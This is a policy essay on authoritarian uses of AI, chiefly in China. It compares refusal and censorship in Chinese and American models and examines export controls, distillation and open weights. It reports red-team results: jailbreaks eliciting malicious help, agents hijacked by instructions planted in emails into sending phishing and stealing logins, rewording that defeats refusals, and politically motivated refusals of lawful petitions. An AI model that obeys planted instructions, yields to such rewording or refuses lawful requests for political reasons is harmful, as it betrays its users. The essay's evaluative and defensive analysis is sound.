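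The evidence on newer models is much weaker. The ASPI study draws on procurement documents, company filings, job advertisements and state media, mostly from 2023 to 2025. In most of these sources, Chinese agencies and vendors describe their own systems. They have reasons to exaggerate how well the systems work, but little reason to invent the repressive purposes. The Human Rights Foundation paid for the study, and ASPI was founded to advise the Australian government on security.

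In February 2025 Hangzhou announced that its "City Brain", a platform that combines data from across the city, was using DeepSeek's R1 model to help process that data. Many local police bureaus made similar announcements that year. One in Gansu province said its system could analyse the movements of suspects and vehicles to help decide where to send officers. Fujian's prison administration said it was using DeepSeek to combine prisoners' communications, family background and risk assessments into profiles that would predict their behaviour. A compulsory drug rehabilitation centre in Wuhan wants its system to warn staff when an inmate's emotions fluctuate abnormally, which could lead to inmates being punished for being upset.

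China's courts and prosecutors have gone further in using AI. By October 2024, 89 judicial bodies, including 28 courts, were using a language model from iFlyTek. A case-handling system that iFlyTek built for Anhui province reportedly cut the time prosecutors spend reviewing a case by 50% to 70%. Faster prosecution helps a repressive state, but Chinese courts acquitted only 418 people in 2024, so defendants already had little chance of acquittal before the software arrived. Ryan and colleagues conclude that AI increases existing threats to defendants rather than creating new kinds. They judge the use of generative AI in urban surveillance to be at a relatively early stage.

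AI has replaced more human work in censorship than in any other part of repression, but its limits are also clearest there. Software now does much of the scanning and deleting. Yet when ASPI researchers read more than 100 job advertisements for content reviewers, they found that companies still wanted people with "political acumen" who could recognise satire, coded language and newly sensitive topics. Reviewers also correct the software's mistakes, and engineers use those corrections to improve it. The researchers expect better AI to shrink the remaining human role. However, the most common salary was 3,000 to 6,000 yuan a month (about $420 to $840), so replacing reviewers with an expensive model would save little money.

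Fergus Ryan, the study's first-listed author, has since argued that the Chinese state also uses generative AI to "engineer reality", in CIVICUS's *The State Is Using Generative AI to Engineer Reality Through Informational Gaslighting* (2026). If he is right, language models can supply an official account in place of the true one a censor removes, though how far people believe it is a separate question.

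The Chinese government is developing language-model tools to monitor text, audio and video in the minority languages Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean, and has begun testing some of them. It also wants to use them on speakers of those languages abroad. The state is paying for specialized models because DeepSeek and most other commercial models are not good enough in these languages, and companies have little reason to build expensive models for so few customers. Such monitoring would be a serious loss for people who had some privacy because few censors could read their language.

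### What would a frontier model add?

Anthropic expects frontier AI to make surveillance and repression cheaper, far more pervasive and more sophisticated. It does not compare frontier models with older ones, though the case for a lead depends on that comparison. *AI-tocracy* measured an effect on protest, but only for face recognition. The ASPI study covers language models, but it records where agencies adopted them, not whether adoption helped those agencies catch more dissidents or prevent more protests.

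When a security service reads messages in bulk, a model's price probably matters more than its quality. If a billion people each sent fifty messages a day, and each message were twenty tokens long (tokens are the word fragments a model processes), the service would have a trillion tokens to read each day. At ten cents per million tokens, a small model could read them all for $100,000 a day. A model that cost a hundred times as much would need $10 million a day, or over $3.6 billion a year. It would make sense for the service to run the cheap model on everyone and use the better one only on the few people it flagged. The service would need enough chips to do this, but not the newest model.

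A repressive government can also tolerate errors that would ruin a commercial product. In Xinjiang, the people wrongly flagged suffered the consequences and had no effective way to object. Rulers care more about the software missing someone who is organising a strike or a protest, so a better model would help them most if it found people the older one missed.

That gives frontier models some plausible uses. They might understand jokes and code words that now require a human censor, or read Uyghur well without special training. They might also carry out a long investigation by themselves, connecting accounts, payments and meetings that no officer has time to compare. Hacking is the most convincing case. A security service with a model like Anthropic's Mythos Preview could break into the phones of exiles and journalists who had avoided ordinary surveillance. This is an inference from what the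 model can do, and neither the ASPI study nor *AI-tocracy* documents such a use.

Chinese agencies seem to want new models quickly. Within weeks of R1's release in January 2025, Hangzhou announced that it was using the model. Police may have had work for a better model, or local officials may only have wanted to please Beijing, which was promoting AI throughout government. If police did have work for it, holding back Chinese developers would delay some repression, but a lead of the present size would delay it by only about seven months. A larger lead would not take away the models police already have. R1 was nearly two years old by the end of 2026, and any agency can keep running it because DeepSeek published its weights.

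A lead would matter most if AI could replace enforcers altogether. Nothing in the Chinese evidence comes close to that. Police in the city of Jiujiang have deployed more than 560 drones, but these watch people and do not arrest them. To do without loyal officers, a government would need machines that could use force and AI that could direct them reliably, which today's cheap models can't do. This is the most serious danger that advocates of a lead describe, but existing repression provides the least evidence for it, because police, guards and prosecutors still carry out that repression.

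## Do American and Chinese models behave differently?

Chinese models are much more likely than American ones to refuse questions about Chinese politics, and researchers have measured this difference well. The best American models also resist dangerous requests better than Chinese models do. But safety varies at least as much among American companies as between the two countries, so a developer's country is a better predictor of what its model will discuss than of how safe the model is.

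### Questions about Chinese politics

*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) tested nine models, four of them Chinese, on 145 questions about Chinese politics. The topics came from events that censors had removed from Chinese social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually. The Chinese models refused to answer 30% to 60% of the time and the Western ones 0% to 3%, according to CEIAS, a research institute. When the Chinese models answered, they wrote less and made more mistakes. The gap narrowed on less sensitive questions, so weaker technology can't fully explain it. All the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but the developer's country mattered more than the language.

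Pan and Xu compiled their questions in June 2023 and tested several models that are now obsolete. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests more recent models and has a better control. It uses requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as organising a petition, and each request has three versions that are identical except for the names of the cities and the government. This table shows how often each group of models refused the requests in English.

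| Models | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in a fictional place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Two small open-weight (one American, one Chinese) | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

Moonshot's Kimi wrote a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but for Chinese cities it directed the user to official channels. A model that was just cautious, or bad at the task, would have refused all three versions of the request about equally often.

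The Chinese models were also more likely to refuse mobilisation than criticism. They refused 54% of requests to mobilise people in support of a government, but only 42% of requests that criticised one without organising anybody. Chinese censors follow a similar pattern on social media, where earlier research found that they remove posts that could bring people together but often leave criticism up. The models are less selective than the censors, since they still refuse a lot of criticism. Yet they can distinguish the two. When Liu and colleagues asked the models only to classify the requests, three of the four correctly labelled criticism as non-mobilising 95% of the time.

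The evidence that Chinese models avoid politics in general is much weaker. Liu and colleagues compared harmful political requests with equally harmful non-political ones, and found that the gap between Chinese and American models' refusal rates was 18 percentage points wider for the political requests. But when they reassigned the models' country labels in every possible way, about a quarter of the assignments gave a difference at least that large. The difference disappeared when they left out two of the American models.

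American models also treat China differently, refusing 23% of the requests set there and almost none of the others. The refusals may be meant to protect users, since organising a petition in Shanghai can be dangerous, or they may come from the training data. Liu and colleagues note that these data include text from state-controlled media, so the Chinese state can influence them without any power over the developer. GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave more Beijing-friendly answers in Chinese than in English, according to *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Using an American model therefore doesn't guarantee an uncensored answer, particularly in Chinese.

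Results depend heavily on which questions researchers ask and what they count as a refusal. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) tracked refusals on a wide range of social topics from July to September 2025 and found that DeepSeek refused only 2.5% of requests in English and 2.7% in Chinese. Its refusals were concentrated on topics such as free speech in China and the persecution of intellectuals. Counting only outright refusals can hide censorship. When Liu and colleagues repeated their experiment in Chinese, the Chinese models' refusal gap between China and foreign countries fell from 62 points to about 20. One reason is that the models often evaded political requests instead of refusing them, doing so in 23% of their Chinese answers and 2% of their English ones.

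Some Russian models behave this way too. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) asked models about political figures and found that two Russian models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, refused very often when asked in Russian. Some of the study's refusals reflect ignorance, because a model could be counted as refusing when it had never heard of the politician.

However, models from the same country can also differ. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2026) had 19 models describe 3,991 politically relevant people and rated how favourable the descriptions were. Models from China, Russia, the Arab countries and the West differed, but American models also differed significantly from each other on progressive values. Chinese models built for the domestic market differed from those built for international users, even though the same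 government can give orders to the developers of both.

### Does the censorship travel with the weights?

Some censorship happens only in the developer's service, so it does not affect anyone who downloads the weights and runs the model elsewhere. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) sent 646 sensitive topics in Mandarin to DeepSeek's R1 through the company's own interface. Sometimes the service's filter returned only an error message, "Content Exists Risk".

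Other censorship is in the weights themselves. When the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran DeepSeek's models on its own machines, they still repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. The effect depends on the language. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* reports that this Moonshot model agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. A Mexican company that built a customer service tool on Kimi might therefore never notice the censorship that a Chinese-speaking emigrant using the same weights probably would.

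Anyone who has the weights can also retrain them. People have already done this to American models, and one of the nine models that Pan and Xu tested was an "uncensored" version of Meta's Llama 2. Retraining is probably better at removing refusals than at supplying facts that were missing from the training data. Often it isn't necessary. Liu and colleagues used an automated search to reword requests that Chinese models had refused in English, and got the help they wanted in 74.5% of cases. Those requests would help an authoritarian government, but rewording would also help a user trying to get around censorship.

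### Dangerous requests

In September 2025, CAISI, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards. The American models complied with 8%. Anthropic later cited these figures in its case for an American lead. They measure how easily someone can trick a model, which may differ from how often it refuses a plain request.

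CAISI also tested agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools. An attacker can hijack an agent by planting instructions in something it reads, such as an email. Agents built on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as American ones to follow such instructions. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. This mainly endangers DeepSeek's own customers, but a Chinese police force that relied on such agents would also be exposed.

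These results come from the US government, which is one of the two competitors. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced them, saying that the evaluation compared American with "adversary AI" and showed that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". According to NIST, CAISI's mandate includes representing American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. MeriTalk reported that CAISI itself called the DeepSeek results preliminary. These are reasons to seek confirmation elsewhere, though the gap is too large to dismiss as bias. Other researchers can repeat the tests because DeepSeek's weights are public.

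Chinese testers have found similar weaknesses. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, found high risks in Chinese models but anonymised most of the results, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank found that most of the coding models it tested lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks. These institutions have no obvious reason to make Chinese models look bad, so their findings support CAISI's general conclusion, though not its exact figures.

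There is less evidence on newer Chinese models. Anthropic cites an independent assessment from April 2026 that found Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 failed to refuse requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons far more often than leading American models. Anthropic gives no figures, and it competes with Moonshot.

Moonshot released its next major model, Kimi K3, in July 2026, and CAISI tested it jointly with Britain's AI Security Institute. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from developing attacks on software or trying to break into a simulated company network. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the network attack, and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps. The testers had switched off the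 American models' system-level safeguards to measure their capabilities, so the results show that American models were more capable attackers and that Kimi's safeguards were weak, but not how much better American safeguards would have done.

Models from democracies can be just as easy to misuse as Chinese ones. *Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models* (2025) tested ten models with prompts seeking help with weapons of mass destruction. The attempts succeeded 13% of the time with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 94% of the time with a small model from Mistral, a French company. France's free press, independent courts and the European Union's AI law did not make Mistral's model hard to misuse. CAISI compared DeepSeek with OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies that invest most in safety, so its figures do not represent developers in democracies generally.

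### Requests to help an autocrat

The democratic-lead argument is mainly about repression, rather than weapons or hacking, and it relies partly on developers in democracies refusing to help with repression. Liu and colleagues tested whether models would refuse 144 requests for help with authoritarian politics. Several Chinese models were among the strictest when asked directly, but rewording the request made them much easier to get around. Of the models tested, including OpenAI's, only Claude and Google's Gemini both refused often and kept refusing when requests were reworded. These results are preliminary, because AI systems classified the answers and the researchers had not yet resolved disagreements between those systems.

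A high refusal rate can result from censorship. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) measures whether models will help with information operations, which are organised attempts to manipulate public opinion. Chinese models complied less than most Western ones. The study also tested models on claims critical of China that appear in mainstream Western reporting, and found that political censorship explained part of the low compliance of two Chinese developers' models. Claude Opus 5 wrote up 83% of the claims critical of China but only 70% of harmless political ones, so its caution was not specific to China. Ten of the nineteen models treated criticism of China much like any other political topic.

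Claude's and Gemini's firm refusals somewhat support the claim that American developers can refuse to help with repression. These refusals would stop an agency that could only use the models through the companies that run them, but not one that could retrain an open-weight model on its own computers.

### What developers do about safety

Chinese developers have published much less about safety than the leading American ones. Anthropic cites a count for 2025 in which only 3 of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results, and none had published results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that Chinese laboratories recognised the practice of testing for dangerous capabilities but had not adopted it systematically. The Shanghai AI Laboratory is an exception, and its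 risk evaluations use methods shared with testers in the United States and Britain. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 AI agents and found a safety framework for only one of the five from China. It found none for ten of the 30, including several from outside China. The index's researchers warn that Chinese companies may have safety measures that they don't document publicly.

Chinese developers began to publish more about safety in late 2026. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites an analysis of 857 model releases from 2021 to mid-September 2026, which found published safety reports for only 3.6%. Thorbecke uses the figure to describe Chinese practice and gives no equivalent for American companies. Tencent then issued an 81-page report on its Hy4 model that included outside evaluations of the most serious risks, which no major Chinese company had done before.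 DeepSeek paid an outside assessor to test whether its V4 Pro could escape human control. Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, months after the British and American testers reported on K3. Z.ai carried out security reviews before publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 in stages, and Alibaba kept its most powerful model closed.

Chinese institutions had been moving in this direction for longer. In February 2025 they launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which describes itself as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). A year later CAICT added frontier risks to its safety tests (Concordia AI, *AI Safety in China #26*). In September 2026 a new version of China's official AI safety framework explicitly covered loss of control.

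More testing has not yet made the models clearly safer. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* publishes results from a platform that independently evaluates frontier models. In May 2026, it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August, it reported that the platform's risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

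The widest comparison of companies is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). In July, seven experts graded nine developers on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June and a scale from 0 to 4.3. Anthropic received 2.66, OpenAI 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01, Meta 1.32 and xAI 0.65. Among the Chinese companies, Z.ai received 0.88, Alibaba 0.87 and DeepSeek 0.47. The French company Mistral came last with 0.33.

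The American average is therefore about 1.8 and the Chinese average about 0.7, a gap of roughly one point. The gap between Anthropic and xAI, both American, is two points. A government that bought from xAI because it was American would be choosing a company that scored below two Chinese companies, Z.ai and Alibaba.

The index rewards disclosure, which favours American companies, and Z.ai was the only Chinese developer to answer the institute's survey. The index also predates the Chinese changes of late 2026. However, the experts attributed Z.ai's and Alibaba's scores more to Chinese regulation than to the companies' own initiative. The highest score is only a C+, and the experts criticised leading American companies for weakening earlier safety commitments.

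### Law, resources or being behind

Chinese and American models might differ because of the law, because Chinese developers have less money and computing power to spend on safety, or because their models are less advanced. For political censorship, the evidence points mostly to the political environment. A shortage of chips cannot explain why a model helps with a petition in Canada but refuses the same petition in Shanghai. Weaker technology cannot explain it either, because the models recognise the distinctions they fail to act on. Chinese developers also have a legal motive to censor, because they must register a public AI service before launching it. CEIAS counts 611 services registered by November 2025.

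But the studies do not prove that the law caused the censorship. Pan and Xu warn against drawing that conclusion from their comparison, and Liu and colleagues could not separate the effect of regulation from the effects of training data or of safety training on political answers. The American models give a rough idea of how much of the censorship might come from sources shared by developers everywhere. Their refusal rate was 23 points higher for requests about China than for requests about other countries, compared with a difference of 62 points for the Chinese models. The remaining 39 points could reflect the law, but Chinese developers may also train on more text from state media. A better test would compare one developer's models before and after a change in the rules, or the versions it sells at home and abroad.

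Chinese law explains much less of the difference in how models handle dangerous requests. China's rules require companies to prevent illegal output, and nothing in them encourages a model to help with malware. Resources probably matter, since safety testing takes staff and computing power that Chinese companies could otherwise use to catch up. Yet Alibaba scored almost the same as Z.ai, a far smaller company, and xAI has raised enormous sums. The share of its resources that a company chooses to devote to safety seems to matter at least as much as the total.

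Chinese developers' lag could explain both their weak safeguards and the recent improvement. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, NIST's CAISI estimated that Chinese models trail American ones by about eight months. A developer whose model can barely hack anything has little reason to build safeguards against misuse by hackers. Moonshot restricted its model's hacking abilities only after K3 had sometimes taken over a whole simulated network. But Beijing was also giving more attention to AI risks at the time, so government pressure could have produced the same change.

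Researchers could separate these explanations by comparing a Chinese model with an American one of equal ability, which would usually be about eight months older. According to NIST, CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek included one American model that performed about as well as DeepSeek's best. But the announcement gives a single jailbreak figure for all the American models combined, so it does not show how that model compared with DeepSeek's on safety.

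## Can a lead keep AI out of authoritarian hands?

An American developer's safeguards cannot restrain a government that gets the model, or one nearly as good, some other way. The government or its companies can obtain American chips and build their own model, rent such chips abroad, train on an American model's answers, download published weights, or open an ordinary account. American officials and developers have tried to close these five routes with mixed success, mostly through measures that make it harder to build a frontier model. Few of these measures make it harder to use a model that is good enough for the government's purposes.

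### Chips bought or smuggled

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China. The H200 is a generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which remained banned. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, put the policy into effect in January, as it announced in *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). It now reviews applications for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips case by case instead of presuming refusal. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), sales to China may not exceed half of the manufacturer's shipments to American customers. An outside laboratory in the United States must also test the chips.

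The department approved far more chips than companies delivered. Between December 2025 and May 2026 companies asked to ship 3.4 million chips, and the department approved 879,000, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). It approved 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, though the Pentagon lists both as Chinese military companies. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of the approved chips had shipped by May. In July the official in charge told Congress that H200 exports had been "minimal", according to Shepardson and Freifeld. Sales then rose, and in the quarter to 25 October Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation, about 2% of its revenue. In November it stopped shipping them without giving a reason, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says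 it will stop selling some AI data center chips*.

Beijing did more than Washington to keep the H200s out of mainland China. About 600,000 were in Hong Kong pending approval to enter the mainland, and several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 each, Financial Express reports. The Chinese government wanted its companies to buy domestic chips instead, a policy it could reverse at any time. Chinese firms also bought more than a million gaming and design graphics cards that fall just under the American limits, according to 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice and publishes on the risks of AI.

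Smugglers also supply restricted chips to China. One network relabeled restricted Nvidia chips with an invented brand and smuggled or tried to smuggle at least $160 million worth. Enforcement can reduce this trade. After the US threatened to restrict shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began to require export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%, according to 80,000 Hours. But that figure covers only servers that crossed the border, and Chinese companies could still rent those that stayed in Malaysia.

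American enforcement has been slower. Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major Nvidia customer, was accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. Commerce agents investigated it for months, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them and the case went to the Justice Department, according to *New York Times* reporting summarised by Lau and colleagues. The department maintains that it followed proper procedure. The US did not restrict exports to Megaspeed until 23 November 2026. By then the *Times* had reported that a former Megaspeed executive close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was suspected by US intelligence of working for China, which Beijing denies. The export-control bureau has also lost 101 employees, or 19% of its staff, according to a Bloomberg analysis cited by Tom's Hardware.

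### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not import restricted chips could rent them in another country. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department had advised that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. ByteDance was a leading customer of Oracle's and Google's clouds by January 2025, according to the analyst Dylan Patel in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*.

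Renting is the largest channel through which China gets American computing power, according to 80,000 Hours. Most of the rented capacity is in Malaysia and Singapore. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, because sending their training data over the internet could have taken months. They planned to train a model on about 300 rented servers and fly home with it.

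The department closed much of this gap with an interim rule that took effect on 19 November. The rule measures computing power as total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each number processed

Under the new rule, chip suppliers need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will give a company headquartered in China access to more than 12 million TPP. The threshold applies to a single site or several linked ones, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Nvidia's H100, the H200's predecessor, performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold is equivalent to about 750 H100s. The rule also covers customers that train models on a Chinese company's behalf, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases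 New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days to get a licence.

Early signs suggest that the rule has some effect. Moonshot cancelled a $150 million lease of Blackwell chips, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule might cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, which suggests that a lot of chips were being rented. But a few weeks is too short a time to tell whether Chinese companies will rent from other providers or go without.

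The rule itself also has two weaknesses. *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that it exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that social media companies and online shops use to rank what people see. Social media platforms can also use this software to bury political posts. The second weakness is that the rule may not survive in court. WilmerHale notes that the bureau had asked Congress for a law on remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one.

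### Do chip controls backfire?

Opponents of tighter export controls warn that the controls will help China build its own chip industry. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) compares them with a 1998 law that put American communications satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts. The writer, who voted for that law as a congressman, sees the same thing happening with chips. By his figures, Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. He adds that lost sales leave American companies with less money for research, and that customers who choose a Chinese system are hard to win back.

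Supporters point out that the United States makes about 50 times as much computing power as China, according to 80,000 Hours, partly because export controls also cover chipmaking machines and fast memory. Huawei could equip only about 16% of this year's AI chips with Chinese-made memory. Anthropic reports that executives at leading Chinese laboratories describe the shortage of computing power as a main constraint and blame export controls for it. One, at a large Chinese cloud company, called the effect of supplying restricted American chips "huge, really huge". Anthropic benefits from controls that hold back its competitors, but these executives had no obvious reason to make American policy look effective.

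Huawei started so far behind Nvidia that its output can nearly double and still be only a few per cent of Nvidia's. It is hard to tell how much of that growth the controls caused, because Beijing began its main chip programmes years before them. The H200 episode also weakens the argument that selling American chips to China keeps it dependent on them. Once Washington allowed the imports, Beijing held them back to protect its own manufacturers. The controls do not seem to be depriving Nvidia of revenue at present, though that could change if demand fell. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia's interim chief executive told investors the November rule would not reduce total sales, because other customers were already waiting for the chips.

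A stronger objection to chip controls is that shortages give Chinese engineers a reason to find more efficient methods. DeepSeek reported training a strong model for under $6 million. Anthropic replies that finding such methods takes experiments, which also need computing power. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) agrees that companies with less computing power find experiments harder, and reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on it in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) combined. So scarcity probably slows Chinese developers overall. But methods that make models cheaper to run also make mass surveillance cheaper, so the controls could delay frontier models and still make censorship easier.

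### The three bills in Congress

Congress is close to writing tighter controls into law. By 4 December 2026, its leaders had agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. For the three bills to become law, both chambers still had to pass the defence bill, which Congress has done every year for half a century, and the president had to sign it.

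The AI Overwatch Act would stop Nvidia and other manufacturers from selling Blackwell-class chips to China, and would restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips abroad. The remote access restrictions would give the November rule a firmer legal basis. Eastland reports that the sales ban would last at least 18 months, but Lau and colleagues report that a recent draft made it permanent. The government already bans these sales, so the new ban would mainly stop a president from allowing them, as Trump did with sales of the less advanced H200. A House committee approved an earlier version of the bill by 42 votes to 2 in January despite White House opposition, according to Roll Call (2026). The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that by November the White House had contributed provisions on overseas data centres but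 had not endorsed any of the three bills.

The Chip Security Act would address smuggling by having the Commerce Department require a way to track the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad. The chip industry's association called such mechanisms untested and possibly infeasible. Nvidia, which belongs to an industry group that made the same objection, has since announced that it will require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its tracking software.

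The MATCH Act aims to limit China's ability to make chips. As introduced, it would give allies 150 days to adopt American restrictions on chipmaking equipment before the United States imposed them directly on foreign companies, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026). This matters most to the Dutch company ASML, which expects about 20% of this year's revenue to come from China. Negotiators softened one part of the bill so that companies like ASML could still service restricted machines in China with American permission.

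All three bills are about hardware, so they would not stop a Chinese developer from copying an American model by training on its answers, or stop anyone from downloading a model's weights.

### Distillation

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the most detailed public account of Chinese developers copying an American model. Anthropic accuses three companies of exchanging over 16 million messages with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributes more than 13 million of the messages to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It used technical records to trace some of the accounts to particular researchers. When Anthropic released a new model while MiniMax was still collecting data, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

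DeepSeek's campaign was the smallest but the most relevant to repression. It asked Claude for inoffensive alternatives to politically sensitive questions, such as those about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic believes that DeepSeek wanted these to train its own models to steer users away from banned topics. If so, DeepSeek used an American model to help build Chinese censorship, through requests that looked harmless individually.

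In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of a larger campaign involving 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts in six weeks, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. These are one company's claims about its competitors, made while it was asking Congress to penalise those competitors. However, Wildeford and Bearman's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* notes that OpenAI and Google published evidence of similar campaigns. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai attribute the accusations to American unease about China's open models.

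Distillation may cancel about half of what the chip controls achieve. Based on computing power alone, researchers would expect Chinese models to be about 13 months behind, but their test scores are about six and a half months behind, according to 80,000 Hours. It cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that distillation closes roughly half the gap, as much as quadrupling China's supply of chips would. Together, these figures imply that distillation explains nearly all of the difference, leaving almost nothing for Chinese researchers' own ideas, which seems to overstate the effect of distillation. Chan argued in testimony to a House committee in April 2026 that distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent and that Chinese laboratories have published real innovations.

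Developers look for repetitive patterns in their traffic, ban the accounts they find, check new customers more carefully and share information with one another. There is little evidence that these measures stop determined companies. One reseller of access ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced each one that Anthropic banned. Alibaba's alleged campaign began two months after Anthropic published its findings and continued after a White House memorandum in April condemned the practice, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba Of Large-Scale AI Theft*. Osmonbekov (2026) points out that export controls don't cover the practice either.

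Keeping a model away from the public should work better, because nobody can distil a model they cannot query, but the developer would lose most of its customers. Even if models stay public, distillation can narrow an American lead but could not by itself overturn it, because a company that learns mainly by copying has to wait for something to copy. The gains may still accumulate. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, warns that Chinese developers keep what they learn from each generation of American models, just as AI may be starting to speed up its own development.

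### Published weights

In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them from the army's Academy of Military Science, had adapted one of Meta's early Llama models into ChatBIT, a military tool for gathering and processing intelligence. They trained it on about 100,000 records of military dialogue. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Meta had no way to enforce it because the researchers were running their own copy. The model was outdated, as Meta said, but the researchers evidently still found it worth adapting. They did not disclose whether the army used the tool.

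By 2026 the Chinese army no longer needed an American model for such work. According to Anthropic, it was buying systems built on DeepSeek's models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and support hacking. Chinese developers now publish many of the strongest open models, which any government can download, so keeping American weights secret restricts other governments less than it did in 2024.

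A developer can effectively counter misuse only before it publishes a model's weights. It can test the model for dangerous abilities, remove some of them, or keep the weights private, as Alibaba now does with its most powerful model. After publication, the developer cannot recall any copies, and anyone can train away the remaining safeguards.

### Ordinary accounts

A government employee can also use an American chatbot the way anyone else does. OpenAI reported in February 2025 that it had banned accounts whose users wanted help with a tool for monitoring social media. Their sales material claimed that the tool sent Chinese security services real-time reports on protests in the West. In October 2025 OpenAI reported banning more accounts with apparent links to Chinese government bodies. One user wanted help drafting a proposal for a system that would compare the travel and police records of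 Uyghurs and other people considered high-risk. By then OpenAI had acted against more than 40 networks, including ordinary fraudsters, since it began publishing such reports in February 2024.

These cases show that officials and contractors do try to use American models for repression, and that a developer can catch them. The cases are also the best evidence that a developer in a democracy can withhold help. When people use a developer's own service, the developer has a record of every request and can refuse requests, close accounts and warn others. It cannot see what people do with weights they have downloaded or models they have trained themselves. Even on its own service, OpenAI can report only the users it caught, and nobody knows how many it missed.

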